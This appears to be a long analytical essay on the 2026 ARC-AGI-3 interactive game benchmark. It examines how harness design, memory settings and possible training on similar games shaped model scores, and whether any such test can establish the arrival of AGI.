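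The first of the foundation's two conclusions in *ARC-AGI-3* was that the text format did not hold the models back. The 97% score on TR87 supports this well, because a model that could not read the grids or send valid moves would not have scored that high.

Its second conclusion was that engineered harnesses do not carry over from games their designers know to games they don't. The example is poor support for this, because the harness did carry over to TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers were working on. BP35 shows only that the harness did not carry over to every game.

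The Duke team's own entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* supports the same conclusion. It is a coding agent that searches a log of the game and writes short Python programs to analyse it. The team reported a score of 50.2% on the 25 public games. The entry is dated 13 March 2026, so its model was no newer than those the foundation tested for the launch. If this was the same harness that the foundation tried, the three games it was designed around contributed at most 12 of the 50 points, and at least 38 came from the other 22.

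Tufa Labs then won the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition, which uses hidden games. ARC Prize (2026) describes the winning entry as a small open model that treats each game as a coding problem, much as the Duke harness does. The entry only had to beat the others, but its win is evidence against the idea that such harnesses work only on games their makers have seen.

### OpenAI's two settings

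On 29 July, OpenAI published an experiment with a much simpler change. Its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The company wrote that it was puzzled that Sol did badly at two-dimensional games that members of the public could play. Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem in graph theory, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

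Chollet's theory offers one explanation for the low scores, since it predicts that a model can excel in a field it knows and be poor at learning a new one. When OpenAI looked at the records of play, it found a more mundane explanation for at least part of the problem. Sol spent a long time on every move because it was interpreting the game from scratch each time.

OpenAI ran the games again with two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaced old history with a summary when space ran out, instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels.

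OpenAI also estimated from the foundation's human records that the average tester would have scored 48% on these games. By that estimate, the two settings closed 25 points of the 35-point gap between Sol and the average tester.

The scoring formula may exaggerate how much play improved. It squares efficiency, so a model can triple its score by finishing the same levels in 42% fewer moves. Sol also finished more levels in at least one game, so its gain did not come entirely from using fewer moves.

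OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the settings were not specific to the games, and any customer could switch them on. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI reported one score for both settings together, so it is unclear whether Sol gained more from keeping its reasoning or from keeping a summary of what had happened.

Research on much smaller models suggests that the answer depends on task length. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on tasks that required tracking changing conditions. When the models reasoned afresh at each step, keeping their earlier reasoning made little difference. When they did not reason afresh, keeping the earlier reasoning cut errors from about 5 to 1.5 per 100 decisions in one model and from about 10 to 1 in the other. In longer episodes of 16 turns, keeping all of the earlier reasoning helped one of the models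 even when it reasoned afresh. An ARC-AGI-3 game can last hundreds of turns.

### Memory, tools and instructions

NVIDIA changed much more than two settings. It used new tools to connect the games to AVO, a coding agent it had first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent has lasting memory and can write and run code, and a supervisor program intervenes when progress stalls. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, AVO finished all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%, compared with what NVIDIA called a 30% baseline for the model alone.

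The baseline matches Opus 5's official score of 30.16%, which comes from the semi-private games, so the baseline and AVO's result are probably for different games. The foundation also does not count scores on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI. By August, developers had had five months to study those games and had reported scores of 99% or more on them for at least three other systems. AVO's result is good evidence that a harness can make an enormous difference to a model's score, but weak evidence of how Opus 5 would do in a game that was new to both the model and AVO's designers.

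Smaller experiments are more useful for separating memory from other kinds of help. All the scores below are for the public games. The foundation produced two of them itself, and the rest are self-reported scores that it did not verify.

| Model | Setup | What the setup provides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hermes | Memory, files and code | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Continual Harness | The same kinds of help, plus a program that reviews past play and revises the agent's notes and routines | 20.5% |
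| Opus 4.7 | OpenClaw, run by the foundation | Memory and code | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | NVIDIA's NOOA, with plain files for notes | Code and a 50-line set of instructions | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | NOOA with its memory system | The same, plus organised memory | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The foundation's harness | Visible replies only | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Private reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
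| GPT-5.6 Sol | NOOA with its memory system | Code, instructions and organised memory | 85.1% |

The three results for Sol make the cleanest comparison. Ordinary memory raised its score by 25 points. NOOA, which *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes, added another 47 points by also letting Sol run code and telling it how to build a working model of each game. Those instructions are the kind of help the foundation wanted to exclude, even if they fit in 50 lines.

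General-purpose agents did much less for earlier models. OpenClaw and Hermes both let a model keep notes and run programs, but Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored under 10% with them. Gemini is especially relevant because it was one of the four models in the launch scores. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that Gemini finished 70 levels with Hermes but needed, on average, 15 times as many moves as humans. With Continual Harness, which Karten's team had adjusted for these games, it finished 64 levels with about one and a half times as many moves as humans. So the model could finish more than a third of the levels, but it used its moves efficiently only when the software made it turn its discoveries into reusable routines.

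That may not require elaborate software. *PRO-LONG* (2026) started with a simple coding agent and added little more than a complete, searchable log of past moves. With later models, the agent came within 2 to 4 points of the best earlier harness while using about a fifth as many tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for.

### How the foundation came to publish two scores

The foundation first answered OpenAI's post by defending its standard approach as the fair way to compare companies. Chollet then softened this position. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or that contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer could use. He said the foundation had been discussing with OpenAI how to test its models, especially with regard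 to compaction. He admitted that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if the foundation reported the settings and the cost.

This fits the reason the foundation gave in March better than its practice did. The foundation had always said it wanted to test general-purpose products as their makers provided them.

The two scores in the article's headline comparison are hard to compare because they came from different games and different test setups. OpenAI's 38.3% was on the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% was on the semi-private ones.

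When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published results from two setups, which it said measured different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface and leaves each model to decide what to write down. The foundation still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The foundation promised to report and label both from then on.

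The adapter is not simply the Standard harness with more memory. *When the harness decides success* (2026) lists three differences:

- The adapter sends the model's earlier private reasoning back to it.
- It summarises old turns instead of dropping them.
- It leaves out the instruction to take notes.

That paper measures the contribution of each part, but only for one Google model, with a single run of each game per configuration.

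Scores have sometimes been published without naming the harness that produced them. OpenAI's launch material compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. intenex noticed a note in the same material estimating that Sol would have scored about 30% with Astra's setup. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admitted that it had repeated the mismatched comparison in its launch coverage. In November 2026, ARC Prize's results page still listed Sol at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column, without identifying the harness used for each.

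With the setup held constant, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra with the Standard harness, and from roughly 30% to 99.9% with the adapter, if OpenAI's estimate is right.

### Astra with and without its memory

The foundation ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

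| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. It also saved money. ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved under both setups at the same effort.

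More reasoning effort raised scores a great deal without the adapter but hardly at all with it. This is what one would expect if OpenAI was right about Sol, because a model that can read its earlier conclusions doesn't have to work out the game again on every move and so has less need to think hard each time. TNW pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

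The bottom row is also relevant to the question OpenAI left open. Astra's score there rose from 35.2% to 96.7% on the "none" setting. If that setting turns off private reasoning, as its name suggests, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain would have to come from the other differences, most likely the summarising of old turns.

The loss of private reasoning may also explain the odd dip at low effort. A model that does no private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do a little reasoning in private, which is then lost. However, the foundation reports single runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

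The foundation's testing policy, as published by ARC Prize, also limits the cost of each run on the semi-private games to $10,000. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, so the foundation evidently made an exception. Strictly enforcing the limit would have stopped the Standard runs long before they finished.

### What the March scores measured

In March the foundation tested how well models could learn a game while losing their private reasoning after every move and their oldest observations after a few dozen moves. Human players had no notepad or code interpreter, but they remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. Of the setups the foundation has used, the adapter comes closest to the human test because it gives a model continuous memory and no extra tools.

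The foundation can reply that deciding what to remember is part of intelligence, and that a model told its reply would carry over should have used it for notes. Astra's score of 62.7% gives this some support, because it shows that a good enough model can finish a large share of the games under nearly the same conditions as in March, apart from the clearer prompt. The models must have improved enormously in six months, and no change of harness can account for the rise in scores.

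In the spring, ARC Prize had blamed the models' reasoning for their failures. It studied 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the models often noticed what a move did without working out the rule behind it. Lost history can't explain all of these mistakes. In the game CD82, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and saw on its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two, although it still had access to both observations.

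The diagnosis of GPT-5.5 is much less certain. The foundation wrote that the model kept reopening questions instead of settling on a theory, and concluded that it had difficulty compressing what it saw into one. A model that cannot read its own earlier reasoning would behave much the same way. The reasoning records also came from outside the scored runs, because GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the default setup and the foundation had to use a special mode to get any. Within three months, the same model was scoring 50.2% on the public games with NVIDIA's software.

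The low scores in March were not good evidence that the models could not reason. With a log, a code interpreter and some advice on method, models from that spring scored about as high on the public games as OpenAI estimated the average tester did. They seem to have lacked the ability to organise an investigation without being told how. Even with memory and code, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 stayed far below the human average when left to plan for themselves. That is a real shortcoming by Chollet's standard, enough to support the foundation's claim that AGI was absent. But it is narrower than a general failure to reason, and the gap between 100% and less than 1% greatly exaggerated it.

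How much the test setup exaggerated the models' weakness is unknown, because the published results don't include the most direct experiment. It would run the four launch models on the semi-private games with their makers' own memory settings and no code or advice. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also lack official scores with the prompt that tells them they can keep notes. In June, the foundation declined to spend $40,000 on re-testing six models, which is slightly less than it cost to run Astra once, at high effort, under the Standard harness.

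## What the rapid rise in scores showed

Semafor reported that Chollet had predicted a rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress toward AGI. Whether it was depends on why the scores rose. A model will score higher if it has become better at learning, but also if it keeps more of its earlier reasoning or if its developer has trained it on many similar games.

### The scores by date

All the scores below are for the 55 semi-private games. The foundation began publishing Provider Adapter results only in September, so the earlier models have none.

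| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6, the best of the launch models | 0.5% | — |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| Spring | Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | — |
| About 1 June | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
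| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | not given | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These figures come from the foundation's pages, except the Standard scores for October and November, which come from a report by the technology news site Paktechstan on the ARC Prize results of 4 December. The foundation's results page does not list the harness used for each score, but its figures for Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match the adapter scores in Paktechstan's report, so Carbon's 99.1% is probably an adapter score too.

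Part of the early rise in OpenAI's scores may come from the clearer prompt that the foundation introduced in June. GPT-5.5 played under the old prompt and carried no notes forward, whereas Sol played under the new one. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are a cleaner comparison because both had the new prompt and ran at high reasoning effort. The score rose twentyfold between them in under eight weeks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

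GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, but Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points under the Standard harness. No model had come close to 100% under that harness by December.

The scoring formula also makes the rise look more sudden than the underlying change. A player must finish each level to reach the next, and later levels carry more weight. Suppose a model plays a six-level game, has the same chance of finishing every level it reaches, and matches the human baseline whenever it finishes one. If that chance increases, the model's expected score rises by a larger percentage than the chance does.

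| Chance of finishing each level | Average score for the game |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 96% |

A model with a 50% chance of passing each level will finish all six only once in 64 attempts, so it rarely reaches the levels that count most. Raising that chance to 90% multiplies its score by seven. The real models also lost points for wasted moves, and their chances varied between levels, so these figures don't estimate their reliability. They do show how fairly steady improvement could produce a curve like the one in 2026, though a model that fails 1% of levels is still vastly better than one that fails 80%.

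Not every new model scored much higher on the games. In the autumn, ARC Prize tested several smaller models that did well on the older, static puzzles but hardly better than the launch models on the games, so a high score on the puzzles does not guarantee a high score on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on the games in October, when the larger Opus 5 had already scored 30%.

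### How GPT-6 Astra played

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calculated that it used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person who finished. The official score barely reflects this because each level's score is capped.

Before the launch, the foundation expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because a model that solved a game would probably need far more exploration than a person. It now reports that a leading model that "understands" a game usually plays it about as efficiently as people do, so the best models' scores mostly measure whether they learned a game at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception in Karten's experiments, where it had finished many levels very inefficiently.

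Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, roughly 20 times what the foundation paid its human testers, who received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished. The foundation points out that most of a tester's fee pays for their time, and it puts the electricity equivalent of their brain's energy at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing Astra's cost with that figure is unfair to Astra, because the price of an AI model covers far more than electricity.

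#### The notes on S5I5

The foundation found the notes that Astra wrote for itself most striking. In S5I5, a public game, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra referred to each mechanism by the number of its colour.

On the 219th screen of its game, Astra's notes included "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" and "14=1". ARC Prize explains that these record the level, a rotation and the mechanisms' lengths. Astra was on level 8, the hub was in a position Astra had labelled 2, and mechanism 14 had a length of 1. The arrow probably means mechanism 8 was pointing down.

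The same notes contained a plan: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Mechanism 8 grows to length 3, mechanism 10 shrinks to length 2, and then mechanism 8 shrinks to length 1. Since mechanism 8 is later shortened, the first step evidently prepares for the second. A player who always chose the move that seemed to bring the goal closer would be unlikely to find such a sequence.

By screen 235, Astra was also keeping a list of where to click. The entry "14+=(59,11)" meant that clicking the cell at those coordinates lengthened mechanism 14. Other entries gave the controls for shortening mechanism 9 and rotating the hub. With the lengths, the plan and this list, Astra could work out its next clicks without rediscovering what each control did. For example, if each click changes a length by one, extending a mechanism from 1 to 3 takes two clicks on its "+" control.

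A few short lines like these can preserve the important information from hundreds of screens that a model can no longer see. They also combine separate discoveries into one plan, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in CD82.

Astra went further when the foundation ran it in PRO-LONG, the coding agent with a searchable log of past moves, where it could write programs. In TU93, the maze-like game, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It later wrote one for combat and another to predict how patrols would move, and it used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

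These examples are good evidence of what Astra did but weaker evidence of why it could do it. The foundation chose them, and a model could write notes like these either because it had worked out a sensible method itself or because its training had rewarded the method on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation in July and had written its own equations for reflections. The foundation thought Astra's notes stood out for their precision and for how much they expressed in a few symbols.

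### The foundation's verdict

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" and said it had met the standard the games were built to set. Astra scored above human level on the foundation's measure of action efficiency. But the foundation described the result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" and wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Chollet was among those who reviewed the foundation's post before publication.

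The foundation said it had made clear at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, although its launch post did not mention this. The reason it gave in September was that the games are tightly limited in scope and format. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed goal, while real work often has neither feature.

This is a fair reading of the result and fits the foundation's definition of AGI. But the foundation had the same information about the games' format in March. If it had put this caveat next to the scores at the launch, fewer people would have mistaken the test for a signal of AGI's arrival.

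### What the contest winners add

Systems other than companies' models also improved. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition with 72.56%, according to Paktechstan's report on the ARC Prize results. Its code is public and its system runs offline, so it cannot use a company's model over the internet. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

Tufa Labs had published an earlier version, called The Duck, when it won the June milestone prize. According to ARC Prize, that version's software turns the game state into variables in a live Python session, and an open model, Qwen 3.6, reasons about them, writes and runs code, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats the process. The model has 27 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models.

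The Duck lets the model view the board as an image, as a grid of text characters, or through a tool that zooms in on one region, and the model chooses among these as needed. When the history becomes too long, the software deletes the oldest messages and keeps the instructions and recent moves. The team found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse than it did when improvising. The team credited its progress to better underlying models and their ability to use images.

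The December system may differ from The Duck, but nobody would call an offline contest entry AGI for scoring 72.56%. Its makers had months to study the format and adjust their software to it, so by Chollet's 2019 argument some of the system's skill is theirs. A score in the seventies therefore cannot by itself show that a system is generally intelligent, whoever built it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the Standard harness, but it played different hidden games and had no code interpreter, so comparing the two scores does not show which system learns better.

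The result is still impressive because Tufa Labs had never seen the competition's fully private games, so its system had to work out their rules during play. The public games were also a poor guide to the hidden ones. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who took third place in June, found that results on the public games did not reliably predict a team's position on the leaderboard.

Astra's score is better evidence of general ability than the score of a contest entry, which only has to play the games. OpenAI sells Astra as a general-purpose model, and people use the same model for spreadsheets, programming and mathematics. It also played without any software designed for the games.

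The other half of the competition shows how well specialised systems can do on this series of tests. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives this figure. The previous year's winner had scored 24%. Four teams passed 85% in 2026. One system with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for the same test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model, had scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 about a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles.

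Part of the improvement reflects more people trying. Teams submitted 98,208 entries across the two tracks in 2026, compared with the 15,154 that Chollet and colleagues counted in the single track of 2025.

### Better memory as an explanation

Better memory handling explains most of the difference between the two columns of scores. ARC Prize also found that Astra's runs with the adapter finished about 3.7 times faster overall. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize in the competition's paper track with a method that lets a model use code to search a complete record of its play.

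Memory handling cannot explain the rise within the Standard column, because every model there had to rely on recent history and its own notes. Opus 4.8 could carry notes forward and still scored 1.5%. Later models may have become better at judging what to write down. Without the adapter, Fable 5.2 loses 16 points, GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 and Gemini 4 Argon loses 48. Anthropic's earlier models tended to put their reasoning in their visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps, so Fable 5.2's smaller loss may be due as much to that habit as to skill.

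If memory were the main cause, the gains on new tasks should depend mostly on how long the tasks are. A model should improve a lot at jobs that take hundreds of steps, such as repairing a large program, and hardly at all at puzzles that fit in a single message. Older models should also improve when given the same memory features, as Sol did. These gains would be useful, but they would come from letting a model use what it had already learned, not from faster learning.

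### Training on similar games

Opus 5 provides the best evidence that companies trained their models on similar games. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed the model after ARC-AGI-3's format became public and had not explained the jump in its score. Without seeing any of the hidden games, a company could pay people to label useful moves, mistakes and recoveries in similar games, then use reinforcement learning to reward a model for exploring and working out rules.

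Developers could work from the 25 games the foundation had published, step-by-step records of people playing them, and many replays of AI models. By July, independent developers had also shown which method worked. ARC Prize lists several of their systems, in which a model builds a working simulation of each game or tests its theories against the recorded history. One of them, Retrodict, requires the model's theory to reproduce everything that has happened so far before the model can make another move.

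Guanghan Ning tested the suspicion on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Anthropic's Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from another company. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Opus 5 had beaten Anthropic's Fable models by about 10 points. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

On one of Ning's puzzles, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It cannot have learned those rules by playing, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle. On another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from this genre, although Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used.

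Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the puzzle with common mechanics may not have tested novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

Ning's evidence is more persuasive about the size of the gain. If Opus 5 had simply become much better at learning unfamiliar games, it should also have scored clearly higher than Fable 5 on Witness. Kamradt is right that two puzzles cannot settle the matter. The Decoder does not report a Witness score for Astra, so the suspicion about Opus 5 may not apply to the later model.

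The small models' low scores are slight evidence against this explanation. If practice on similar games were enough to score well, Anthropic could presumably have given Haiku 5.5 the same practice, yet it scored under 3%. But Anthropic may not have bothered to do this for a cheap model, or small models may benefit less from practice.

If training on similar games produced the rise in scores, the model should do very well on new turn-based puzzles with a grid, a few controls and a definite way to win. It should do worse, and its lead over older models should shrink, when a task changes the format or combines the rules in ways the training did not cover. Ning compared this to AI programming, where models first mastered simple tests such as HumanEval, then harder competitions, and eventually did practical work. On that view, targeted practice can lead to general ability if developers keep widening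 the range of tasks, but models score highly on the first popular test long before then.

In its post on Astra, the foundation neither applies the discount for direct targeting that it promised in March nor discusses how OpenAI trained the model.

### Better learning, and whether it appeared elsewhere

The remaining explanation is that the models became better at learning unfamiliar things. Astra had not seen the semi-private games, yet it finished nearly all of their levels, usually in fewer moves than people needed. It also organised its own investigations, which earlier models had done well only when directed.

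*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps show what may have changed. Its software, Schema, makes a model investigate a game as a physicist might. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened and plans its moves by trying them in the program. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, about seven times its score in the foundation's harness.

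That figure is somewhat inflated. Schema reran any game on which Sol scored below 80, this time at maximum effort, and kept the better result. The developers also knew the public games. But they had not changed the model, so Sol evidently had most of the component skills but did not combine them systematically on its own. Astra wrote compact rules and checked its predictions without anyone telling it to. These habits should help with many kinds of unfamiliar problem if they came from general training, but may not carry over if they came from thousands of similar games.

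A better learner should improve at any new task that gives it some feedback, even one that has no grid and doesn't obviously resemble a game. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited.

One small example comes from a homemade text adventure, in which the player explores a dungeon by reading descriptions and typing commands. According to derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 was the first model to complete it with the author's software. At one point the model guessed that a crank turned the entrance hall, went to check, and dropped the idea when it found nothing had changed. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock and tested that. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure this kind of learning, which here happened in plain text. However, the author had adjusted the software the night before, and Fable 5 had already worked out the rotating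 room in two trials out of three.

Broader tests of Astra gave mixed results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, ranked Astra first, but the Artificial Analysis index put it almost level with Sol.

The near-tie is weaker evidence against better learning than it looks, because a test of existing knowledge gives a fast learner no chance to learn during the test. Astra's large gain on AutomationBench's professional tasks is not strong evidence for better learning, because its improved ability to operate a computer would help with office tasks whether or not it learned faster.

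According to Paktechstan, ARC Prize said in its December results that the 2026 proofs of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems drew on the same abilities as the ARC-AGI-3 games, namely setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. It also said the year had shown that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

That is plausible, but the order of events complicates it, because Sol had already solved an old problem in graph theory when OpenAI was puzzling over the model's low score on the games. One explanation is that a model can do original mathematics without being good at learning games, which would make success in mathematics poor evidence of faster learning. The other is that the Standard harness kept Sol from showing an ability it already had, which would mean that some of the later rise in scores reflected an ability that had existed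 for months.

A rapid rise in scores counts as progress if the games were new to the model and its developer had not specially prepared it. Astra's results meet the first condition, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether they meet the second. The rise shows a large advance in playing unfamiliar games of this kind, though that is not enough to support Chollet's claim if "progress toward AGI" means progress at learning in general.

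Researchers could test this fairly easily by inventing tasks that look nothing like the games, such as a card game with unusual rules, a small artificial language or a fictional tax code, and giving them to Sol, Opus 5 and Astra with the same memory features. They would then count how many attempts or corrections each model needed before it performed reliably. If Astra needed far fewer than Sol on every task, training on grid games would be a poor explanation of its lead.

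## Whether any test in the series can announce AGI

In his December 2024 post on o3, Chollet wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this criterion, a single test can show that AGI is absent but not that it has arrived, because a model that passes may fail the next one. In spring 2026, the foundation took low scores as proof that AGI did not exist. That September, it declined to treat a near-perfect score as proof that AGI had arrived.

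### Why a fail counts for more than a pass

An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is AGI. They expect an AGI to pass a certain test 98% of the time, since a system that can learn whatever people learn should be able to learn this too. They give a model that isn't AGI a 50% chance, because it may have practised on similar tasks or simply be good at this kind. Out of 1,000 such models, they would expect these results:

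| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Not AGI | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 596 | 404 | 1,000 |

Of the 404 models that fail, only 4 are AGI, so a fail lowers the probability that a model is AGI from 20% to about 1%. Of the 596 that pass, 196 are AGI, so a pass raises that probability only to about 33%.

Failing the test is stronger evidence against AGI the more rarely an AGI would fail it. If the test setup were so awkward that an AGI passed only 70% of the time, a failure would lower the probability of AGI to 13% instead of 1%. This is why the dispute over the harness mattered so much to the claim that AGI was absent.

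How strongly a pass suggests AGI depends on how often systems short of AGI pass. If only 5% of them could, a pass would raise the probability of AGI to 83%. Lukas Donkers, the game developer, seems to have expected a low figure. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he guessed that only a system from "a completely new paradigm" would saturate ARC-AGI-3, and that no big lab would do it by spending more money and computing power. Astra, a big lab's commercial model, saturated it in under six months. Unless Astra works very differently from its predecessors, existing methods were better at this than Donkers thought, and a pass is weaker evidence than it would have seemed in March.

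The history of the series also suggests that systems short of AGI pass fairly often. AI systems have beaten the first two tests, and the foundation regards none of those systems as AGI. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes labs tuning their systems to the logic of the puzzles. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that even their program, which has no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at $0.000035 per puzzle.

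Astra's other results are a further reason for caution, because they show that a model can improve hugely on the games while getting worse at other things. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), the model lost about 80 rating points on one version of GDPval, a test of office work, and also did worse on banking support and on reasoning over long texts.

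In June 2024, before any model had come close to passing, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Chollet what it would mean if the biggest language model reached 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year. Chollet answered that one would have to look at how the model did it, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorisation. In the example above, such training raises the 50% and so makes a pass weaker evidence of AGI. This is why it matters that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra was trained on similar games.

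Passing several different tests would raise the probability further. With the same invented numbers, a second pass would bring it to 49% and a third to 65%, while a fail after that would drop it to 7%. But this assumes that the tests are independent. Tests made by the same people with similar aims are not, so each further pass would raise the probability by less than calculated here.

### Whether the goalposts moved

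After Astra's result, some readers thought the foundation should concede. In a Hacker News thread about OpenAI's launch, intenex argued that the model with its harness was "effectively AGI", in the sense that it had passed the most famous benchmark designed to measure progress toward AGI. The complaint is understandable. The foundation had told the public that AI could not solve these problems and that AGI therefore did not exist, but after AI solved them, the foundation went on building a harder test.

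The foundation can reply that it said this in advance. In the spring, its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, called the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". Donkers had also said publicly that saturating the games would not mean AGI. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about the previous version.

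Knoop said on launch day that work on the next test, ARC-AGI-4, had begun, and OnPageNews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) reported in April that the foundation was recruiting someone to lead it. The foundation therefore did not devise the test to avoid conceding to Astra.

So the charge fails if the goalpost is the foundation's definition of AGI, which stayed the same from March to September. Only the tests changed, and the foundation had always treated them as samples of what the definition covers.

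The word "definitionally" causes a different problem. On its website, ARC Prize gives its design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" and its mission as making benchmarks that highlight the remaining gap. It therefore looks for tasks that current models fail, so people will almost certainly be far ahead when a new version launches. That lead shows that people can learn something AI cannot, but it reveals very little about how much else AI cannot learn. If AI could learn 99% of what people can, a test built from the last 1% would show the same gap at launch as one built when AI could learn half.

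This doesn't matter under the strict definition, where a single task that people can do and AI cannot is enough to rule out AGI, but it matters a great deal to anyone who would allow an AGI a few odd weaknesses. People have odd weaknesses too, and a search in the other direction would quickly find tasks that AI can do and people cannot.

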